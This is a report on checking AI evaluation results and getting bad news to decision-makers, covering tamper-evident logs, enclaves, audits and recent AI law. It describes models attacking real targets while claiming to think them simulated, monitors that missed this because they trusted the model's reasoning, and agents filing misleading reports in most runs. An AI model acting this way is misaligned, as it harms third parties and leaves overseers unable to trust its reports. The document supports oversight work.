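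### Plant problems, ask a second team, run it again

A committee can test its reporting channel by having someone plant known problems in the data and checking whether the report mentions them, as the overclaiming study did. Suppose the analysts report 7 of 10 planted problems and 14 real ones. If real problems are as easy to spot as planted ones, the analysts are catching about 70%, so there are probably 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 real problems, six of which the report missed. The person who plants the problems should keep a private list and remove every planted problem before anyone makes a decision.

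Catching every planted problem is weak evidence that a search is thorough if there are only a few. Anthropic's wide search found all four incidents the company already knew about, which is encouraging, but a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The staff who designed the search also knew beforehand what those incidents looked like.

Known problems can also reveal specific blind spots. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated that as true. A committee that knew only the monitors' average accuracy wouldn't learn that a model's written reasoning could cause them to miss an incident.

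Asking a second team to analyse the data takes more work. To keep the analysis blind, the second team should receive the raw data and the question but not the first team's conclusions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second person label 48 of their claims this way. Agreement between the two labellers was 0.89, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second labeller was a co-author, though, so an outside team might have agreed less.

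The overlap between the teams' findings can also indicate how many problems both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 problems, the other finds ten, and eight appear on both lists. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's problems. If it also found two-thirds of all problems, there are 15 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so only about one is missing. If four problems appeared on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 30, and 12 would still be missing. The estimate will be too low if the teams share blind spots, which is likely if both use the same AI model to read the transcripts.

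Anthropic's second review of its own incidents shows that the interpretation of the same records can change substantially. In July, it attributed the breaches mainly to a faulty test setup, because the models had been told they were offline and appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew its claims about what the models believed because those claims had relied on what the models wrote. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task despite considerable evidence that the targets were real.

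A decision-maker who read only the July account might have fixed the tests without changing the model. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but it was reviewing its own work and already knew its earlier conclusions. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

Repeating the test takes more resources than any other check. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged when an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers restarted the run from different points, the model usually continued attacking. The company now thinks the model may have stopped by luck.

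A single run can easily mislead in this way. If a model stops only 30% of the time, one run still has a 30% chance of showing it stop. An estimate from 100 runs would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may not apply to real systems, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

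Whoever repeats the test should set it up from scratch where possible, because rerunning it with the same settings will probably repeat any configuration fault. Two teams can agree completely about the transcripts even if the test was badly configured.

### Can a committee rely on an automatic checker?

A committee that receives hundreds of reports might have an AI system check them all. Suppose the checker catches 80% of misleading reports and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and one report in ten is misleading. Out of 1,000 reports, the results would be:

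| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 flagged reports, or about 47%, are misleading. Of the 830 reports that pass, 20 are misleading, or about 2.4%. The committee should therefore treat a flag as a reason to have someone read the report, not as proof that it is misleading. If the committee automatically rejected every flagged report, it would reject 90 sound reports along with the 80 misleading ones.

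A pass is more informative, since it lowers the chance that a report is misleading from 10% to 2.4%. That may be good enough for a routine software update. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, 2.4% is still high, so staff should check the important claims themselves.

These percentages depend heavily on how common misleading reports are. If only one report in 100 is misleading, about 7% of flagged reports will actually be misleading, and staff will be tempted to ignore the flags. In the overclaiming study, about 55% of agents' runs ended in a misleading report. At that rate, roughly 21% of the reports that passed would still be misleading. A committee needs a rough estimate of the underlying rate to interpret its checker's results, and it can get one by having people check a random sample of all reports.

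People should also check some of the reports that pass. If they read 59 of the 830 in this example, and recognise any misleading ones they read, they have about a 77% chance of finding at least one of the 20 misleading reports. The checker's mistakes may have a common cause, so finding one missed report can help staff find others.

The committee also has to stop authors from revising and resubmitting a report until the checker passes it, which is much like testing a model until it passes. If an agent can resubmit a misleading report twice, and each of the three attempts has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is almost half. The committee should therefore see every version the agent submitted.

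### Making omissions visible

All these checks work better on what a report contains than on what it omits. A standard form can help, because an empty field shows readers that something is missing. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) introduced such a form, along with software that fills in much of it from public sources.

Each Evaluation Card links a score to the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule behind it. If a developer claims that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", a collection of mathematics problems, the card shows which version of the test and which group of problems produced that number. It also shows whether anyone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the result, and whether different reports of the same test are comparable.

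When a field is empty, the completeness score falls. Researchers see a list of the missing settings, and other readers see a plain sentence, for instance that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. The cards don't give grades or set a pass mark. That probably makes developers more willing to use them, but readers still have to decide whether an omission matters.

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, and found that public reporting was very incomplete:

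- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing.
- On 180 pairs of models and benchmarks reported by both developers and outsiders, the developers supplied none of these settings. The outsiders supplied 16.6%, which is also poor.
- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the expected documentation.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs.

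The 10.7% figure may make the documentation look worse than it is. The software had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so many fields could be empty because it failed to collect the information. The settings may also exist in a company's private files. The findings are good evidence that the public can't check most published scores, but they don't show how complete the reports given to executives are.

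In 52% of the few cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, some scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of those gaps could be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for random variation. It would still be worth asking why two testers got different results before basing a decision on either.

The cards would not solve the problem of a team that runs a test ten times and reports only the best score. Reuel and colleagues leave decisions made during testing, such as pilot runs, to preregistration, in which a team records its plan before testing starts. The card has a field for a link to that plan, but none of the benchmarks in their collection had it filled in.

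STREAM, another recent standard, covers how developers' model reports present tests of dangerous abilities, starting with chemical and biological ones, so it is closer to what a deployment committee reads than a general database of benchmarks is. But STREAM covers less of the process. Reuel and colleagues, who compared the standards, class it as a partial reporting framework that doesn't include data from individual runs.

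Whichever form a committee uses, it should require two entries before testing begins, the decision the result will inform and the action each possible result will trigger. The plan should also fix the scoring rule, since the way refusals were scored alone decided whether GPT-5.4 crossed the warning threshold on OpenAI's biology test. Recording both the rule and the actions beforehand would prevent anyone from choosing a rule after seeing the scores.

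## Can evaluation records be made tamper-evident?

A plan recorded before testing offers little protection if the team can edit it afterwards, and the same is true of scores, logs and approvals. Cryptography can make these records tamper-evident, meaning that anyone who checks can see if they were changed, but it can't stop someone with access to a file from changing it. The basic tools run on any computer and cost almost nothing. Proving that a specific program produced a score is harder and takes special hardware or a lot of computation.

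### Hashes, signatures and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces a 64-character hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A committee that has kept only the hash of a 500-page report can therefore check years later whether a document is the same report.

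A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. They use the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if somebody has changed the file or signed it with a different key. A valid signature doesn't show that the file's contents are true.

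A hash chain protects a whole log because each entry includes the previous entry's hash, so the latest hash depends on everything in the log. The following example uses a toy hash simple enough to compute by hand. It adds the score to the previous hash, multiplies the sum by 37, adds the run number and keeps the last three digits. The company in the example requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 45% or more on a danger test.

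| Run | Score | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 000 | 37 × (0 + 42) + 1 = 1,555 | 555 |
| 2 | 61% | 555 | 37 × (555 + 61) + 2 = 22,794 | 794 |
| 3 | 43% | 794 | 37 × (794 + 43) + 3 = 30,972 | 972 |

Suppose someone later changes the score in run 2 to 41%. The hash of that entry becomes 054, because 37 × (555 + 41) + 2 = 22,054. But the entry for run 3 still lists the previous hash as 794, so the two hashes no longer match.

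A careful forger would also recalculate run 3, using 054 as the previous hash. That gives 3,592, or a hash of 592, and the log is consistent again. Nobody who saw only the log could detect the change, but the latest hash is now 592 instead of 972. An outside auditor who wrote down 972 on the day of the third run would detect the forgery by comparing the two. Someone outside the team that keeps the log therefore has to hold the latest hash. Signing the entries doesn't remove this need if the team also holds the signing key, since it could sign the forged version.

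The team should send out a new hash often, because the team can rewrite anything it has added since the last one. It should also send the same hash to several people or publish it. Otherwise, it could keep two chains and show a different one to each reader. The hash needn't reveal the scores if each entry also contains a long random string. Without that string, an outsider could try every possible score until one produced the same hash.

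A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was first recorded. If an agent records 61% as 41%, every hash will still match. To prevent this, the computer that runs the test has to produce and sign the record itself, in a way its owner can't interfere with.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into, because the processor encrypts its memory with keys that outside software can't read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how the chip can also prove which software it is running. Each chip derives a private signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and signs the result.

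Checking this signed statement from another computer is called remote attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks. The signature must come from a genuine chip, the hash must match the approved software, and the statement must include a random number that the checker has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new.

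The hash is useful only if the checker knows what the software does. Trask and colleagues want anyone to be able to rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. They point out that if the software lets an administrator log in, the administrator could change the program after the chip has signed the hash. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. An attested record is much harder to fake than a spreadsheet, but Bicakci acknowledges that a government with detailed knowledge of the chip might be able to do it.

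### The Attestable Audits protocol

In June 2025, four researchers at the University of Cambridge proposed using enclaves for safety tests. In their design, the developer keeps its model secret and the auditor keeps the test questions secret. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe the following steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
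2. An enclave starts up with publicly available software and creates a new pair of keys. The hardware signs a statement containing the public key and the software's hash.
3. The developer checks the statement, encrypts its model so that only this enclave can read it, and loads it. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
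5. The hardware signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. The enclave publishes the result and the statement in a public log, then shuts down.
6. When a customer uses the model, a new enclave fetches the published statement and refuses to run any model with a different hash. The customer receives each answer with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its result.

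A customer can therefore verify, without seeing the model's weights or the test questions, that the model answering them is the one that got the published score on the agreed test. They don't have to trust the developer or the auditor to report the score honestly.

In the fifth step of the paper's pseudocode, though, the hardware signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the result, which the enclave publishes separately. A developer that copied this literally could prove that the test had run but not what the score was. In the main text, the signature covers the result, so the omission is probably a slip, and it would be easy to fix. Schnabl and colleagues also say a real system would need protection against someone reusing an old record, which they leave out.

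They tested a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, which they compressed to fit in memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions on many subjects; XSum, which tests summarisation; and ToxicChat, which checks for toxic replies. The speeds and costs below are for tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

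| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Graphics processor (GPU), no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The paper reports that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but the prices it lists work out to about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. At the enclave's speed, a transcript of 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours, compared with eight minutes on the GPU. The prototype is therefore adequate for short questions but too slow for the long agent tasks that frontier evaluators now rely on.

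Most of the delay came from using an ordinary processor, and newer GPUs support enclaves directly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with its protections on and off. The protections slowed a language model by only about 1% to 3% on a well-configured system, but could slow it by 30% to 40% under standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but they report that NVIDIA found much the same. They measured only speed, not whether the protections hold. Still, slowdown is no longer a good reason to reject enclaves for models that fit on one machine.

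### Who has used enclaves for evaluations?

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, on the first known trial between two organisations. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used public stand-ins for anything secret, testing GPT-2, an old model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The two sides reviewed and signed the code before it ran. The process took 28 minutes. The code ran for just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

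In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outside evaluators test a proprietary model with secret questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test of harmful content in the local context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

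The pilot shows that a major developer is willing to load a commercial model into an enclave for outsiders to test. But its purpose was secrecy, and it provides weaker evidence that the results are authentic. Trask and colleagues are frank about why in *Double Blind Evals*:

- Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, so AVERI couldn't have all of it inspected. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
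- Outsiders can't independently rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, on Google's own cloud.

AVERI's staff also scored the responses, so an attestation from the enclave couldn't verify those scores. The paper doesn't publish any. Anyone who suspected Google of substituting another model would have to trust Google on several points, although a substitution would have been much harder than in an ordinary remote test.

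The pilot couldn't have informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite either, since Google had released it in 2025. None of the accounts of these trials describes an executive or committee relying on an attested result. More trials may follow, because NIST, the US standards agency, has begun a collaboration with OpenMined that will use the same software for evaluations. Trask and colleagues now regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, which fits what happened in the 2024 trial.

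### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove that a model with a given hash produced a given score without showing anyone the model, and nobody would need to trust a chip manufacturer. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists three properties that such a proof needs: an honest prover can convince the checker of a true statement, a dishonest prover can't convince the checker of a false one, and the checker learns only that the statement is true. These proofs require a lot of computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving a single inference by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 inferences would take more than ten days, and a long agent run involves far more than 1,000 inferences. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered the computation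 prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Of the two methods, only enclaves are currently practical for frontier models.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof shows only that a given piece of code produced a certain output on a given model, and the code might contain a bad test. If a scoring program counts any answer containing the word "sorry" as safe, an enclave will run the program as written and sign the misleading score.

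The summary can also misrepresent a genuine result. If the hardware signs a record showing no sabotage in five runs, a briefing that says "verified free of sabotage" would misstate what the authentic record shows. Attestation could even make the briefing more persuasive, because readers may assume that "verified" applies to the conclusion.

A proof for one run also doesn't show whether the team discarded nineteen others. All twenty could have valid signatures, and picking the best one would bias the result just as it does with unsigned runs. The Attestable Audits protocol limits this problem by requiring the auditor to load the secret questions for each run, so the auditor knows about every attempt. But developers already have the questions for many of their tests and can run them without an outsider present.

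### Numbering runs in advance

A register can expose missing runs. Before testing, the team tells a registrar which model, test, settings and scoring rule it will use and how many runs it plans. The registrar, who must be outside the team, issues consecutive numbers for the runs. Each signed record includes its number, and the committee gets the registrar's list with the report. The team must then provide a result or an explanation for every number.

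For example, suppose the registrar issues numbers 101 to 110 for runs of a dangerous-capability test, and safeguards are required if the average score reaches 45%. The report gives an average of 42% over eight runs, with numbers 104 and 107 missing. The eight scores total 336, so the two missing scores would have to total at least 114, an average of 57%, to bring the average of all ten up to 45%. If none of the eight scores exceeded 46%, the missing runs could plausibly have just crashed, and the gap probably doesn't matter. If the scores ranged from 25% to 60%, the committee should see what happened in 104 and 107 before it decides.

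A team might stop a run that is going badly and record it as a crash. Whoever hosts an enclave can always switch it off, so an unfinished run should come with its partial transcript and the reason it ended. The committee should also ask whether the team restarted the run under a new number.

Unregistered test runs are harder to detect. A team could test ten checkpoints privately and register only the one that passed. The company can program its testing system to refuse any run without a registration number, and the registrar can compare the list of registered runs with the computing bill. Where possible, an outsider should keep the questions until the team has registered. Someone could still copy the questions onto a separate system, but they would have to deliberately evade a control rather than just leave a run off the list.

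Medicine offers some evidence that registration changes what people report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare that outcome in advance, two (8%) did. Other things changed too, including the standard care that patients in both arms received, so registration may explain only part of the drop. But its size suggests that choosing outcomes afterwards had made many treatments look better than they were.

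### Is the tested model the one in use?

A genuine score doesn't help a committee if the company then releases a different model. Meta, for example, got a leaderboard place for Llama 4 with a version that nobody could download. Inside a company, this is simple to check and doesn't require an enclave. The test record contains the hash of the model file, and release software compares it with the hash of the file about to go live and stops the release if they differ.

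Comparing hashes doesn't show whether a change is dangerous or trivial, because altering a single number in the model changes the hash completely. The company needs a rule for which changes require new tests, and someone has to apply it. The model file is also only part of what customers use. The system prompt, reasoning setting and safety filters can affect behaviour, so the record should include their hashes too. Bicakci's design for grant reviews similarly uses a signed record that covers the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software.

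Attestable Audits describes a protocol that lets a developer openly test a compressed model and deploy the full one, provided that an enclave has attested that the compressed model was made from the full one. This attestation doesn't prove that the two models behave alike. In the prototype, their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because the researchers also ran them with different context sizes. On a test for dangerous capabilities, a weaker compressed model could score below a threshold that the full model would cross.

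Customers can't hash a model they reach over the internet. They could ask the developer to serve it from an enclave that attests to the software that ran, as in the last step of Attestable Audits. *AI Identity* (2026) describes another approach, SVIP, which aims to use a model's internal states to show that a specific model produced a specific answer.

### Signed approvals

A sign-off is easy to misquote if it is only a remark in a meeting or an email that says "approved". A digitally signed approval would state what the committee decided and include the hash of the report it read, the hash of the model, the permitted use, any conditions and an expiry date. If somebody presented it as approval for a later model, the model hashes wouldn't match. If somebody changed the permitted use from "internal testing" to "public release", the signature check would fail. A director could have used such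 a record to settle the disputes over what OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft had approved.

Signed approvals work only if the people who want the release don't control the committee's keys. Requiring signatures from, say, three of five members would prevent someone from approving a release with one stolen or borrowed key. The committee also needs a way to withdraw an approval when new evidence arrives, so the release software should check a current list of valid approvals as well as the signatures. The rules must require every valid approval to appear on that list. Otherwise, when an approval is missing, an executive could claim that the committee had agreed informally.

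A signature can't show that the signers read the report, understood it or had enough time. It also doesn't give a committee power it lacks. At a company whose chief executive can overrule its safety advisers, the system would have to accept an override. But it could require the chief executive to sign the override and name the model and the report in it, so that nobody could later describe it as the committee's approval.

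## Which duties and protections help bad news reach the top?

A signed override shows who accepted a risk, but somebody first has to tell that person about it. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that slower testing would delay the launches. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cite The New York Times, so it is third-hand. The lawmakers complain that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter didn't mention the warnings.

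If the account is right, the bad news did reach executives, but they were the ones worried about launch dates. Employees in that position need someone else to tell, and protection from retaliation when they do. Companies can provide both voluntarily, and some laws now require parts of this.

### Whom should evaluators answer to?

When an evaluator's manager runs the product team, the evaluator's pay and promotion depend on someone who wants to launch. The simplest remedy is a separate evaluation department with its own budget and a head who has no launch targets. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia similarly recommended that NASA's headquarters safety office have its own funding and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff, so that the programme no longer controlled the people who checked it.

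Evaluators in a separate department may hear less about developers' recent changes. But they can still work alongside developers every day, provided that someone other than the developers sets the evaluators' pay and decides what goes into their reports.

The head of a separate department can also soften a finding, so evaluators should be able to attach a dissent to a recommendation. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's non-concurrence procedure, a staff member who disagrees with a draft document can write an objection, which goes with the draft to the official who signs it. At an AI company, a single page with the disputed conclusion and the result that casts doubt on it might be enough. OpenAI's testers could have used such a page to record their unease about the GPT-4o update, though no test had measured what concerned them.

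A dissent helps only if there is a recommendation to attach it to, and OpenAI's framework did not require one when the company restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. An engineer who objected would have needed a way to bypass their manager and reach someone with the authority to investigate.

### The case for internal audit

In many large companies, that person would be an internal auditor. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, divides responsibility for risk among three groups in its Three Lines Model. Applied to an AI developer, they would be:

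- Research and product teams, which build the models and manage the risks in their daily work.
- Risk specialists, such as evaluation teams and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, who set rules and challenge the research and product teams. They answer to management.
- Internal auditors, who check whether everyone else's procedures work. They answer to the board.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that AI companies should have internal auditors. Dangerous abilities can emerge without anyone noticing, the risks are hard to assess, and directors depend on management to explain them. Internal auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and take reports from whistleblowers.

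The auditors could pick a few recent releases and check whether the committee's report accounted for every run, whether executives received the evaluators' objections, and whether staff made the repairs they had promised. They wouldn't need to repeat the tests. Unlike most outside assessors, they would work at the company permanently, so they could examine a decision that nobody had thought to include in an assessment's scope.

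The collapse of WorldCom, an American telecoms company, shows why auditors need access to directors. In 2002, its internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investments, which inflated its profits. Scott Sullivan, the finance chief behind the entries, asked Cooper to postpone the audit. Her department answered to him for most purposes, but she took the matter to the chair of the board's audit committee. Within weeks, WorldCom announced that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. The false entries had gone on for more than a year by then, so internal audit did not guarantee early detection.

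One objection to internal audit is that it takes money and evaluators' time. Salaries for a team of ten would be trivial for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, but evaluators' time is scarcer, and answering auditors in the week before a release takes them away from testing. Auditors can avoid most of this disruption by examining past decisions, although they will then find problems only after the release.

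Few people can judge whether a sabotage test is hard enough, and AI companies and outside evaluators already compete to hire them. But someone with ordinary audit training can compare a list of runs with a report or check whether an approval came before a launch. A company could start with this work and bring in specialists to judge the tests.

The most serious objection is that an audit can become a formality, since auditors may confirm that every form has a signature without asking whether anyone read the report. Schuett himself warns that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether particular people can spot bad practice. Nobody seems to have measured whether internal audit improves safety decisions at AI companies. The argument for it is based on experience elsewhere, and on directors otherwise learning about management's work mainly from management.

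### What does the law require?

Most AI safety law concerns what companies tell the public and the government. Only a few provisions cover what executives and directors hear.

| Rule | When it applies | Main requirement | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, incident reports, anonymous channel for staff | Outsiders, and directors through the staff channel |
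| EU Code of Practice | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later | Board oversight, internal assurance, outside evaluators | Directors and the EU's AI Office |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Safety framework and incident reports | Mainly outsiders |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audit of compliance | Mainly outsiders |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills, not in force in 2026 | Rules for certifiers and auditors | Outsiders |
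| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Directors, if companies comply |

California's SB 53 has the most specific rule on reporting bad news. It applies to "large frontier developers", which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes as companies that have annual revenues above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must let staff who work on serious safety risks report concerns anonymously. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) says the person who made the report gets monthly updates and officers or directors get quarterly briefings. The company can exclude an officer or director accused of wrongdoing from these briefings.

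A quarter is a long time between briefings in this industry. If reports arrive at random times, they wait more than six weeks on average for the next required briefing. OpenAI took less than a quarter to go from testing Astra to announcing that the model might have Critical cyber capability. A company can brief its directors sooner, and should if the report concerns a model it is about to release.

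The protection against retaliation is also narrow. California's *SB 53* covers disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. An evaluator who complains that a committee saw only four of six test results might not meet either condition. Anonymity may not help much, because if only four people knew about the missing results, a manager could narrow the source to those four.

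SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban applies to what the company says, so it probably doesn't cover an analyst who softens a briefing for the chief executive. The exception could even protect a company whose internal reporting has failed. If staff leave the bad results out of a summary and the chief executive repeats it in public, the statement may be false but made in good faith. A court could still find it unreasonable for the executive to have asked no questions.

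It is hard to tell which companies these rules cover, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. On 26 January, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), by the legal research group LawAI, could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. According to LawAI, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments.

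The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out roles inside a company in more detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta declined in 2025. Its safety chapter asks signatories to make a board-level body responsible for oversight, executives for managing risks, and someone such as a head of internal audit for independent assurance. This division of roles is close to the Three Lines Model. The chapter also tells companies not to retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks, and suggests anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns.

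As Charnock and colleagues note, the code also requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. It exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe and companies that search but can't find a suitable evaluator. The results should inform both the company's own decision and its report to the AI Office. But a company can satisfy the code's requirements on structure with an organisation chart, so regulators will have to look at real decisions to see whether the company works the way the chart describes.

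Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outsider every year to audit their compliance. The auditor might also learn about internal reporting, though that isn't the law's main purpose. For instance, if a company promises in its framework that a safety committee will review certain results, the auditor can ask for evidence that it did. New York's RAISE Act is mainly about disclosure to outsiders. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

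The two California bills concern the people who check companies. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could then have cited the certificate in their defence if sued. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on conduct and conflicts of interest. Better auditors could improve the information directors receive, but neither bill is mainly about reporting to directors.

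The White House Accord could do more inside companies, at least on paper, because it combines an outside auditor with a board committee that could receive the auditor's findings. But President Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI already had such a committee when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators details of every incident. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,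 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers?

On 1 October, two days after OpenAI's president signed the accord, the company fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

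The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, whom METR had contracted to work on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI fired the three a week later.

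The researchers think the official reasons were a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He points out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she reported the latest incident immediately. All three deny giving confidential information to outsiders.

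OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express (2026), it referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She added that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which leaves unclear what it did object to.

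On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor models' reasoning, and support open discussion with outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. The researchers had feared that the company would use the firings to end such work altogether, but it signed agreements with four assessors in November. Critics consider the access too limited.

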